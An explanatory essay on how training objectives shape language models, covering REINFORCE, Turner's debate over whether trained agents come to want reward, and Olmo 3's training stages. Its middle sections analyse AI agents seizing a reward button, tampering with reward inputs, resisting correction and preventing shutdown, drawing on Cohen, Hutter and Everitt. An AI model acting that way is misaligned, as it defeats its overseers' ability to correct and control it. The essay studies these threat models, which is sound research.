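They gave a network a list of the connections in a star-shaped map, where several separate paths lead out from a central point. The network had to write out the path that ends at a given goal. Only one connection leads to the goal, so the network could easily find the path by tracing it back from there to the centre, then write it out in the right order.

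During training, the network predicts each point on the path after seeing the correct points before it. Every point after the first is then easy, because the network can look up the previous point in the list and copy the one it connects to. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. The cheat doesn't work on the first step out from the centre, which depends on which path leads to the goal. Once the network has learned the cheat, the other points no longer produce any loss, so only the loss on that first step is left to train the whole procedure of tracing backwards from the goal.

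The paper argues that this can make the procedure extremely hard to find. If the procedure has five stages and the network could learn any of ten operations at each, there are 100,000 combinations. Under the paper's assumptions, getting a single stage wrong spoils the first token, so a nearly correct procedure does no better than a completely wrong one, and training gets no signal to guide it toward the right one.

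The researchers trained different types of network, including a pretrained GPT-2, on 200,000 examples, which the networks fitted perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, the networks found the right path about as often as random guessing would, or about one time in five when there are five paths. An ideal predictor would have had zero loss on these maps, while one that gave each of five paths an equal chance would have had a loss of 2.3 bits on the first step.

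This failure differs from a better-known criticism of next-token prediction, that small errors add up. A model that gets each token wrong 1 per cent of the time will make at least one mistake in a 200-token answer about 87 per cent of the time. But that model has learned to predict well, and it might recover by checking its work and backtracking. The networks in the star task never learned to predict the first step, so they could not recover this way.

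Two changes to the training helped. Hiding the earlier points of the path removed the cheat. Most networks then couldn't fit even the training examples, but on some of the easier maps they learned the task and did well on new examples. Writing the path backwards, from the goal to the centre, worked much better, and even networks that started from random weights solved the task. The map and the path are the same in both versions, and an ideal predictor could predict either one perfectly. But when the whole path was visible, the networks learned to find it only if the text began at the goal.

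## Theory: from maximizing reward to wanting reward

In reinforcement learning, the ideal policy is the one that collects as much reward as possible. Most alarming claims about reward are about that policy, or about an agent designed to approach it. To find out whether they apply to a network that developers have merely trained with rewards, we can start with how a reward changes the network's weights.

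### The update, term by term

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's weights directly, and most developers of leading language models use some version of them. Ronald Williams published the simplest, called REINFORCE, in 1992. After each episode, meaning one attempt at a task, it changes the weights like this:

new weights = old weights + α × (*R* − *b*) × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

- *s* is the situation and *a* is the action the policy took in it.
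- π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the policy gave to that action in that situation.
- ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) is a list with one number for each weight, showing how much a tiny increase in that weight would raise the logarithm of the probability. Moving the weights along this list makes the action more likely.
- *R* is the reward.
- *b* is a baseline, often the average reward so far, so that a better result than usual makes the action more likely and a worse one makes it less likely.
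- α is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of all the steps.

The action determines the direction of the weight update, and the reward determines its size and sign. *R* doesn't appear inside π(*a* | *s*), because the policy computes its probabilities from the situation alone. An engineer could calculate the reward a week later on another computer and make the same update. Developers can include the reward in the situation, for instance by displaying a running score, but the algorithm doesn't require it.

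Repeated many times, this rule does push up the average reward. For one situation, the average reward is Σ π(*a*) *R*(*a*), summed over the possible actions. Its gradient is Σ *R*(*a*) ∇π(*a*), and since ∇π equals π ∇ log π, we can rewrite this as

Σ π(*a*) *R*(*a*) ∇ log π(*a*)

This is the average of *R* ∇ log π over the actions the policy takes, so each update is a noisy step towards higher average reward. (The baseline reduces the noise without changing the average step.) It is therefore accurate to call REINFORCE an algorithm for maximizing reward, but whether the policy it produces is trying to maximize reward is a separate question.

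### Turner's argument

Turner's 2022 essay is about the separate question of whether an agent trained with reward comes to want reward. By his definition, a reward optimizer would, for example, reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward.

Turner then applies his argument about the trash-collecting robot to someone who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The brain's reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby", and hardly any of them are about reward. If the person walked in thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would strengthen that thought too, and they might eventually come to care about reward for its own sake. He writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and which thoughts it strengthens depends on what the agent was already thinking.

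In a footnote to the essay that complicates his own example, Turner guesses that most people, offered either pizza with no pleasure or pleasure with no pizza, would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry. If pleasure were the brain's reward signal, which he doubts, this choice would make most of us reward optimizers where pizza is concerned.

Reinforcement learning also has convergence theorems, which prove that certain algorithms end up with the policy that gets the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table with a value for every state of the world and repeatedly applies the rule

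value of a state = highest, over the available actions, of (reward now + γ × value of the next state)

Suppose that taking a certain drug brings a reward of 1,000 and that the drug is 100 steps away. If γ is 0.99, the drug is worth 1,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 366, to an agent at that distance. An agent that follows the table will set off to get it unless something nearby is worth more. Turner replies that our own learning doesn't force us to become drug addicts, because we never meet the theorems' conditions. Those conditions require a learner to try every action, which would soon kill it in the real world.

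Turner is right that the theorems guarantee nothing about real agents. But an agent can sometimes predict what an action would bring without trying it, just as most of us know roughly what heroin does without having taken it. An agent that can predict the reward can pursue it on the first attempt, so he needs another reason to expect that a capable agent won't.

He argues that the agent will already care about something else by then. Once his trash-collecting robot understands the reward button, it can foresee that pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting trash. So a robot that cares about tidiness has a reason to leave the button alone. Quintin Pope noted that the robot might still want control of the button, to stop anyone from training it to care about something else. An observer who saw the robot seize the button could easily mistake this for wanting reward.

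Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, and in 2023 he added a note at the top saying so. Model-free methods learn which actions to favour without learning to predict their consequences, whereas model-based methods predict the consequences of several actions and compare them.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has three options: do the task, idle, or seize the reward button. The policy gives them scores of 0, 0 and −10. To turn scores into probabilities it uses the softmax function, which raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. The agent does the task half the time and idles half the time, and the probability that it seizes the button is

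*e*⁻¹⁰ / (1 + 1 + *e*⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.000023

At that rate, it would seize the button about 0.2 times in 10,000 episodes, and about four in five training runs would contain no attempt.

Meanwhile, training makes the agent more likely to do the task. Suppose the reward *R* is 1 for doing the task and 0 for idling, the learning rate α is 0.1, and there is no baseline. For a softmax policy, REINFORCE raises the score of the chosen action by α*R* × (1 − its probability) and lowers the score of every other action by α*R* × that action's probability. When the agent first does the task, the task's score therefore rises by 0.05 and the score for idling falls by 0.05, which raises the chance of doing the task from 50 to 52.5 per cent. The button's score falls by about two millionths.

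After 10,000 episodes, the agent does the task more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Seizing the button has become even less likely, because the task's score has risen relative to the button's, and the expected number of attempts to seize it over the whole run is about 0.02. A reward of a thousand or a million for seizing the button would make no difference in a run where the agent never seized it.

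An accident could still be serious if the reward were large enough. If seizing the button gave a reward of 1, the same as the task, one attempt would raise its score from −10 to −9.9, which is hardly noticeable. If it gave a reward of 100, one attempt would raise its score to about 0 and lower the other two to about −5, after which the agent would go for the button almost 99 per cent of the time. Widely used algorithms such as PPO limit the size of each update, which would slow this down. Turner advises keeping the button away from an agent until it can foresee what pressing it would do, because an early press could train it to seek the button.

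Now suppose that developers start with a pretrained language model that already considers, in 2 per cent of episodes, what its grader will accept. That is nearly 900 times as often as the first agent would try the button. Suppose also that considering the grader adds 0.1 to the model's reward on average. With the same update rule and learning rate, the habit would spread to half of all episodes after about 2,800 episodes, and to about 99 per cent by the end of the run. If considering the grader added no reward, the habit would not tend to grow.

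The 2 per cent and the 0.1 are made up, and we can't work out the values for a real model from the update rule. The first depends on pretraining and the second on how much the model can gain by studying the grader. Considering the grader also isn't enough to meet Turner's definition. A student may think hard about what the examiner wants and still care more about the subject than the mark.

### What Turner has withdrawn

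In 2022 Turner questioned the expectation that an agent would start out thinking "if I put the trash away, I will get reward". If a robot works in a blue room, he asked, why wouldn't it start out thinking that putting the trash away leads to the wall being blue, and end up caring about blue walls? He saw no more reason to expect one thought than the other.

He no longer accepts this for language models. He had argued that reward-seeking would have to start early in reinforcement learning to become an agent's main aim, and that the agent wouldn't yet have a concept of reward. People, he thought, similarly come to value their friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. But a language model has already learned the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so by the logic of Turner's own essay, training can strengthen thoughts about reward from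 the start.

Turner says he missed this because he didn't yet understand language models well and was picturing a robot whose trainer holds a button. He did say in the 2022 essay that he had not analysed what happens when developers begin with a pretrained model. Soon after publishing it, he also changed its claim that reward strengthens the computations that came before it to the broader claim that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.

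He now gives two further reasons for considering reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022. First, models learn from text full of clever AIs that chase reward, and a model that sees itself as a clever AI may do the same. Second, developers have turned out to be good at getting language models to follow instructions, so they could probably make one put reward first if they tried.

Turner still holds that reward is not by definition an agent's target, and that realistic reward functions don't represent goals. He also still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning by itself won't turn a model into a reward optimizer, a prediction that experiments can test.

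### Agents that want reward by construction

For some agents, the question of whether they aim at reward doesn't arise, because their designers define them that way. The best known is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards it has received so far. Each program is a hypothesis about how the world works. For a fixed plan of action, AIXI's estimate of the future reward is proportional to

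Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × (total reward that program *q* predicts for the plan)

where ℓ(*q*) is the length of program *q* in bits. Shorter programs count for more, so a hypothesis that is ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. AIXI picks the action that leads to the highest expected total, allowing for the fact that it can adjust its later actions to what it sees. No computer could run it, since there are infinitely many programs to consider.

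If AIXI had to choose between the task and the button, the number of times it had tried the button would matter much less. It needs only a fairly short program that fits its past and predicts a high reward for pressing. Theorists have also studied agents of this kind that can rewrite their own inputs. Under reasonable conditions, such an agent behaves as if its only task were to survive, because once it can give itself the highest possible reward, it only has to prevent anyone from turning it off or changing its code. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, but he denies that trained networks become more like AIXI as they improve.

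Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would have this problem even if its designers could measure exactly what they wanted. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrates the set-up with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which is always an accurate measure of how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a computer reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward.

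The agent has to work out what it is rewarded for, and two hypotheses fit everything it has seen. The reward could be the number on the box or the number that reaches the computer. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent holds up a card in front of the camera with a 1 written on it. The first hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the second predicts 1. The agent receives 1. Cohen and colleagues describe this as confusing a message with what it refers to. We send a large reward to say that something in the world has pleased us, but the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased us, and no observation can prove that conclusion wrong.

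An agent that reaches this conclusion has a reason to hold up the card for good and to stop anyone from taking it away. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that if anyone deployed a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent, humanity would probably not survive.

Cohen argues that we can't fix this by telling the agent that we care about the world and not about the number. An agent of this kind has only actions, observations and rewards, so there is no place in its program where the sentence "make the world better" would have the right effect. This is less true of a language model, which takes sentences as input and has been trained to follow them. But we would still need to know whether that training taught it to do what we mean or to do what scores well.

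The argument assumes an agent that forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from and acts on whichever predicts the most reward. Cohen builds this into his definition of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how its actions lead to future rewards and then "selects its actions in order to maximize the reward". REINFORCE has no such step. A policy trained with it might learn to reason this way, but the argument doesn't establish whether it will. The ambiguity between the box and the camera still applies to every kind of training, for the same reason the ambiguity between the trash and the button does.

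### Maximizing a reward function without wanting reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study a similar danger in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They call it reward tampering, and it happens when an agent gets more reward by interfering with the process that produces it. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. Its designers want diamonds there, but because of their mistake, the program that calculates the reward gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond.

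The agent can visit a user, who corrects the mistake. It can also step on two tiles, each of which switches the reward for one kind of object between +1 and −1. Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and all of them fit in the goal area. The agent can get at most 1 at a time under the correct rewards and 2 under the mistaken ones. If it steps on the diamond tile while the mistaken rewards are in place, each rock and diamond is worth +1 and it can get 3.

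Everitt and colleagues compare agents that plan equally well but evaluate their plans differently:

| How the agent evaluates a plan | What it does on the grid |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will actually receive | Makes both objects pay +1 and gathers both |
| By today's reward function, knowing that a change would alter its later choices | Avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks |
| By today's reward function, as though its later choices would follow it too | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, and gathers diamonds |
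| By the reward function the user intends, treating the user's corrections as evidence | Goes to the user, then gathers diamonds |

The first agent wants reward in the sense that worries people. The second maximizes a reward function but has no interest in raising its reward by changing the rules, although it resists correction, which is a different danger. So even if we know that an agent plans with a reward function, we can't conclude that it will try to get as much reward as possible. That depends on which reward function the agent uses to judge a future in which the function has changed.

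These results assume, among other things, that nobody else can see or respond to the agent's reward function. If other agents could see it, the agent might change it to look cooperative. Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams of what can influence what. A missing path means that an agent has no reason to tamper, but a path that is present means only that it may have one. For instance, an agent that already gets the maximum reward in every state gains nothing by tampering, even if the path is present.

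Like Cohen, they define a reinforcement learning agent as one that optimizes its reward. They say they are concerned only with outer alignment, the question of whether the objective itself is a good one. They leave aside inner alignment, the question of whether a trained network adopts that objective. Turner's essay is mostly about inner alignment, so he could accept all their results.

### Systems that plan

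Turner's critics say that he excluded the systems that matter most, because any AI capable enough to be dangerous will plan, as people do, whatever is true of a simple policy trained with REINFORCE. History partly supports their view. When Nick Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a reinforcement learning agent's final goal is to maximize future reward, he was describing programs that learn to estimate how much reward each state will lead to. The best-known systems of that decade, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, did search for moves with a high estimated value.

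One test case is AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess by searching through possible moves and using a neural network to judge the positions it reaches. One critic argues that with enough time this search would find the moves that earn the most reward and correct any mistakes in the network's judgement. Programs like this will give up territory or pieces when they are ahead if this makes victory more certain, since they get the same reward for winning whatever the margin. Turner replies that most of the system's skill comes from the network's learned judgements, which may respond to something that went along with reward in the past, such as winning.

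No game of Go could settle this, because winning and getting the reward are the same event. The search also considers only legal moves, and no legal move changes the scoring, so AlphaZero could maximize its reward perfectly and still be unable to tamper with it. Cohen notes in the Hear This Idea interview that AlphaGo starts with the rules of the game, whereas an agent in the real world would have to discover how its actions affect things. Such an agent could also discover where its reward comes from.

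Another critic, a neuroscientist, argues that people do optimize for reward but are bad at it. He thinks we refuse Nozick's experience machine because we vividly imagine the grief of those we would leave behind, and this outweighs the many pleasures we imagine less clearly. He expects a better planner to enter the machine. This account is hard to test, since any refusal can be explained as a miscalculation. Another participant in the discussion doubted that more rational people are much more inclined to choose reward over what they care about.

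A stronger objection is that a model-free algorithm can produce a policy that pursues reward, though not every policy trained this way does. Suppose a machine has two levers and only the left one pays out. A simple network that receives no input, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever. If its weights are then frozen and the payout moves to the right lever, the network will keep pulling the left one forever, like an overtrained rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

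Now suppose we train a network that has a memory and receives each payout as an input, and we switch which lever pays out many times during training. After its weights are frozen, this network might pull the wrong lever five times, get nothing, and change to the other. It has learned to use the rewards it sees to find more reward, although the algorithm that trained it had no model of the levers. So we can't infer that a policy ignores reward just because a model-free method produced it.

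This example shows more about behaviour than about planning, because a simple rule, "change levers after five failures", would produce the same behaviour. The critic who gave the example makes this point himself, and adds that training can also work in the opposite direction, turning slow planning into a quick habit.

### Two targets

One commenter on Turner's essay thought its title could confuse readers by implying that there is only one target. He proposed distinguishing the algorithm's optimization target from the policy's, and no longer talking about what "the agent" optimizes, which could mean either. REINFORCE has reward as its target, as the derivation above shows. It trained both the network without inputs, which has no target beyond pulling the left lever, and the network with a memory, which looks for whichever lever is giving reward.

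Another commenter distinguished three similar phrases. A policy is *optimized for* reward if training adjusted it to get more. It is *optimizing for* reward if it chooses its actions in order to get more. It is *optimal for* reward if no other policy would get more. In our example, training optimized the agent for reward and seizing the button may well be optimal, yet in a typical run the agent never tries the button.

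In these terms, the critics and Turner disagree less than they seem to. They agree on what the algorithm's target is and that a policy's target can be reward. They disagree about how often it will be, and neither the update rule nor AIXI's formula is enough to determine that.

If we say that the network with a memory targets reward, we may still need to ask whether that means the payouts it sees or the actual state of the levers. The payouts are its only evidence about the levers, so if someone fed it false payouts after training that made the broken lever appear to pay, it would pull the broken lever. It has no way to represent the difference between the number it receives and the state of the world. Cohen's agent with the card has worked out that the two can differ, and it deliberately feeds itself a false number.

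## Training records: which objectives modern language models have had

Developers train a modern language model on several objectives, one after another. The companies behind the best-known chatbots publish little about this sequence. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has published nearly all of it for Olmo 3, a family of language models released in late 2025. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage, and the institute has released the data, code and intermediate versions of the models.

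### How Olmo 3 was trained

The version described here, Olmo 3 Think, has 32 billion weights and writes out its reasoning before it answers. It went through six stages:

| Stage | What training rewards | Data | Next-token prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A high probability for each next token | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code | Yes |
| Midtraining | The same | 100 billion tokens, rich in maths, code and questions with answers | Yes |
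| Long-context training | The same | 100 billion tokens, including many long documents | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | A high probability for each next token of an example answer | About 2.25 million prompts with answers | Yes |
| Preference training | Favouring the better of two answers | 200,000 pairs of answers | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Answers that score above average | 104,869 prompts with graders | No |

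The first three stages, which produce the base model, all use the cross-entropy loss and differ mainly in their training text. Midtraining added less than 4 per cent to the number of tokens, but its change of text raised the model's average score on a set of maths tests from 48 to 70. Long-context training then lowered the score to 61. "Next-token prediction" describes the model equally well before and after each of these changes.

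Modern base models are also trained on much more than ordinary human writing. The developers of Olmo 3 included instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for later stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a newer family of open models, reports that the developers generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining. In midtraining, they included records of AI agents carrying out tasks, formatted as chats.

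As *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it, a base model "does not answer you. It continues you." Fine-tuning changes this by training the model on prompts paired with good answers. For a prompt *x* and an example answer made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the loss is

−Σ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability the model gives to each token of the answer, given everything before it. This is the pretraining loss again, so fine-tuning is next-token prediction on different text.

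For Olmo 3, other language models wrote much of that text. The developers collected reasoning and answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and for many coding and instruction-following prompts, they kept only answers that passed automatic checks. A perfect predictor of these filtered answers would write what those models write when they succeed. Prediction training can therefore teach a model to get answers right if someone has already removed the wrong ones.

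### Preference training and the KL penalty

Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, and preference training also trains it to avoid worse ones. In the original preference method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score. The language model may learn to raise its score with flattery or padding instead of better answers, or its writing may become less fluent.

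Developers have therefore often subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the quantity to maximize as the average, over prompts and replies, of

*r*(*x*, *y*)/*c* − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here *r* is the reward for reply *y*, π_ref is the starting model, and *c* is a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting one.

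We can work out which model would score best. Rearranging the formula shows that the score equals a constant minus the divergence between π and the following distribution:

π*(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) × *e*^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*c*) ÷ *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since a divergence is never negative, the best model is π* itself. Suppose the starting model has three possible replies to a prompt:

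| Reply | Starting probability | Reward | Best probability with *c* = 1 | Best probability with *c* = 0.2 | Best probability with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 45% | 0.3% | 0% |
| B | 29% | 1 | 50% | 16% | 0% |
| C | 1% | 2 | 5% | 83% | 100% |

Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley pointed out in 2022 that the formula for π* has the form of Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by how well it fits the evidence, then rescales. Here the starting model supplies the prior and the reward supplies the evidence. On this reading, the trained model gives the starting model's predictions, updated on the information that the reply should be good. If the starting model gives a reply zero probability, so does the trained model, however high the reward.

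This is the best mathematical support for the view that later training only adjusts a predictor. But π* is the ideal result, and training may stop well short of it. The "information" is just the reward, so if the grader gives high scores to flattery, the updated model will flatter. This interpretation also depends on the penalty, which many developers no longer use in the reinforcement learning stage.

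Olmo 3 uses a shortcut for preference training called direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. It solves the formula for π* to express the difference in reward between two answers in terms of probabilities. The loss for a better answer *y*₊ and a worse answer *y*₋ is

−log σ( *c* × [ log(π(*y*₊)/π_ref(*y*₊)) − log(π(*y*₋)/π_ref(*y*₋)) ] )

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. At the start, π and π_ref are the same, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With *c* = 1, if the better answer becomes twice as likely and the worse one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22. If both become twice as likely, it stays at 0.69, although a next-token loss on the better answer would have improved. This objective compares two answers, and neither has to be what any author actually wrote next.

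Ettinger and colleagues, the developers of Olmo 3, built pairs of answers for preference training without asking anyone to compare them. They took the better answer in each pair from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the worse one from a tiny model in the same family. In a test on a smaller Olmo model, the two training objectives had opposite effects. Fine-tuning further on the better answers alone lowered the model's average score on a group of benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while preference training on the pairs raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. The developers suspect that the model had little to gain from imitating the better answers because it had already learned from stronger ones.

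### Reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check

In the final stage, the model writes its own answers and graders score them. For maths, a program compares the result with the known answer and gives 1 or 0. For code, it runs tests. For prompts with precise instructions, such as a word limit, it checks whether the answer follows each one. For general chat, which makes up about a fifth of the prompts, another language model gives each reply a score between 0 and 1.

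The model answers each prompt several times, and the update compares each answer with the others:

*A* = reward for this answer − average reward for the group

If two of eight answers to a maths problem are right, the average score is 0.25. Every token in a right answer gets *A* = 0.75, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25. As in REINFORCE, training makes tokens with a positive *A* more likely and tokens with a negative *A* less likely. It also limits how much each update can gain from changing a token's probability. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, *A* is zero for every token and the model learns nothing from that problem.

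Ettinger and colleagues left out the KL penalty, describing the omission as common practice, and report that training stayed stable. The best model under their objective would therefore put all its probability on top-scoring answers, as in the last column of the table above. If Olmo 3 remains close to its starting point, that is because updates were capped and training was limited in length, and the Bayesian reading doesn't describe the objective at this stage.

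The developers ran this stage for 750 steps, released the model, then continued to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Its scores after each part of post-training were:

| Test | Fine-tuning | Preference training | 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
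| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Quality of chat replies (AlpacaEval) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The biggest gain was in following precise instructions, which the graders checked directly. Another open model shows a similar pattern. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the model scored 80.2 on a related test after fine-tuning and 80.0 after preference training on a fixed set of pairs, but 85.8 after reinforcement learning that included automatic checks of instructions.

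Developers can also put these stages in a different order. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists six Olmo models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The developers of K2-Horizon trained five copies of their largest base model with reinforcement learning, each on a different kind of task, and merged the weights into one model. They then fine-tuned it on about 330 billion tokens of demonstrations, so next-token prediction was both the first and the last objective in its training.

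### Is the finished model still a predictor?

Kelsey Piper credits almost all of a chatbot's intelligent behaviour to the stages after pretraining, so she rejects the claim that ChatGPT writes by guessing likely words. Astral Codex Ten summarises her critics as replying that the later stages are "just extra layers on top of a machine" that runs on next-token prediction.

Olmo 3's records support each side on a different point. The base model solved about 44 per cent of a set of competition maths problems, and the fine-tuned model solved about 96 per cent. The tests were not identical, and the fine-tuned model could write thousands of tokens of reasoning first, so the gap isn't an exact measure of what fine-tuning taught. Still, it fits Piper's claim that much of the useful behaviour appears after the base model is trained. But fine-tuning also trains the model to predict the next token, so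 the gain doesn't show that the model has stopped being a predictor, if "predictor" describes how it was trained.

The commenter's claim that almost all of a chatbot's information comes from the base model is more plausible for knowledge. Olmo's general knowledge score rose from about 76 for the base model to 85 after fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned model could reason before it answered, so part of the gain may have come from making better use of what it already knew. That score hardly changed over the later stages, and factual recall ended slightly lower than after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also gives the model very little information per answer. In the main runs, Olmo's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and each received a single score.

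Piper's demonstration with GPT-2, a 2019 model that she acknowledged was weak, probably overstates the difference between the training stages. A base model trained on millions of instructions, questions and answers would be a better comparison with today's chatbots.

She writes that today's chatbots are instead machines for interpreting text and finding "the response to that text that will get the highest approval from their creators". This description gets the training history right, but it repeats the mistake she objects to by inferring what the finished model does from what training rewarded. Whether a chatbot works out what its creators would approve of has to be tested, and there is some evidence that this kind of reward-seeking can increase during reinforcement learning.

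### How much does post-training change?

One way to measure the depth of post-training is to count the tokens it changes, as Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues did in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). They had a chat model, Llama 2, answer questions by always picking its most likely token. At each point they gave the question and the answer so far to the base model it came from, and checked where the base model ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked it first about 78 per cent of the time and in its top three about 92 per cent of the time. Many of the tokens that changed were stylistic, such as greetings, transitions and safety warnings.

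This is good evidence that the chat model relied heavily on what the base model had learned. However, the method helps the base model a lot by having it predict each token from the chat model's answer so far. In Piper's experiment, GPT-2 didn't begin a poem when she asked for one, but if she had given it the first two lines, many of its next guesses might have matched a chatbot's. The count also treats every token as equally important, although 8 per cent of a 200-token answer is 16 tokens, and changing a single "not" can reverse the advice. Llama 2 also came out before developers began to use reinforcement learning heavily to train models to reason.

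Training stages can also be compared by computing power. By the figures in the Olmo 3 report, training the base model took about 43,000 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of work by one specialized chip). The extra 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips took about 4,700, or 11 per cent as much. Some companies have used a much larger share for reinforcement learning. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its slides showed reinforcement learning using about as much computing power as pretraining.

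The share of computing power used for reinforcement learning doesn't tell us how deeply it changes a model, so it would be wrong to conclude that half of what Grok 4 can do came from this stage. Much of the computing power goes into writing the answers that the graders score, and only part of it into changing the weights. For Olmo's 32-billion-weight model, writing answers took about five times as much as changing the weights. Developers' willingness to devote so much computing power to this stage does suggest that they find it useful.

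### Can reinforcement learning teach new abilities?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to do what its base model could already do, the critics' view of it as a thin layer is more plausible. Researchers often test this by giving the base model more attempts and measuring pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. A base model that solves a problem one time in 20 will solve it at least once in 50 attempts about 92 per cent of the time.

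Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning outperformed their base models when each had only a few attempts at a problem, but that the base models caught up as the number of attempts grew. This suggests that the training made correct answers more frequent but did not enable the models to solve problems the base models couldn't.

The measure can overstate what base models can do, though. Answers in the AIME maths contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce at least one right answer in 1,000 attempts about 63 per cent of the time. Someone who has only one attempt also cares whether the model solves a problem 5 or 90 per cent of the time, even if we don't call the improvement a new ability.

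Clay and colleagues studied why reinforcement learning sometimes has no effect. They trained models to produce a film quotation about a box of chocolates, rewarding only the exact words. One model produced it 3.5 per cent of the time before training and almost every time afterwards. A smaller model that began at 0.5 per cent reached only 10 per cent, and one that never produced the quotation learned nothing. Like the agent that never tried the reward button, these models had to produce the rewarded behaviour by chance before training could strengthen it.

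They then gave partial credit. The smaller model, which now earned more for getting closer to the quotation, reached nearly 50 per cent. They also trained a model on a single AIME problem:

| Reward during training | Ordinary model | Model first trained to avoid the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 0% |
| Only for the right final answer | 10.2% | 0% |
| Also for each of five steps towards it | 92.2% | 0% |

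Clay and colleagues conclude from this that the limit comes from all-or-nothing rewards and that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour the base model almost never produces. They add that the trained model combined partial steps into solutions that differed from their reference solution.

The experiment clearly shows that partial credit can speed up learning, but it is weaker evidence against Yue. A model that solves a problem 3.9 per cent of the time would solve it at least once in 128 attempts more than 99 per cent of the time, so by the standard of pass@*k* it already had the ability. The model that had never given the right answer still didn't give it after training, although its partial scores rose. The grader also knew the steps of the solution, and the researchers tested the model on the problem they had trained it on. Stronger evidence would be a model that learned a method from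 some problems and then solved new ones that its base model couldn't solve in thousands of attempts.

Ettinger and colleagues found that preference training raised Olmo 3's pass@*k* on AIME problems, and they describe this as expanding what the model could work out. However, the preference data included reasoning by a stronger model, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns only from its own attempts.

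Experiments with random rewards are a check on all these results. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues found that some Qwen models became better at maths even when the rewards did not depend on whether their answers were right. Such rewards can't teach a model maths, so the models must have improved by drawing on what they had already learned. Clay and colleagues reproduced the effect when they trained on 100 maths prompts, but when they used a broad set of prompts, the gain was minimal on one maths test and the score fell on another. When they gave random rewards to a fine-tuned Olmo 3 model on maths prompts, its score on school maths problems fell from 86 to about 32 per cent. They think random rewards strengthen whatever answer a model is already most likely to produce, which helps only if that answer is usually right.

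A higher score after reinforcement learning doesn't by itself show that the rewards taught the model anything. Researchers also need to know what was in the earlier training data. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if midtraining text contains the test questions, random rewards can raise scores as much as real ones. They released their data partly so that others could check for this.

### Errors that the prediction objective foretells

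Training history can help explain where a model's abilities came from, and it can also predict the model's mistakes. In their 2023 paper *Embers of Autoregression*, Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter.

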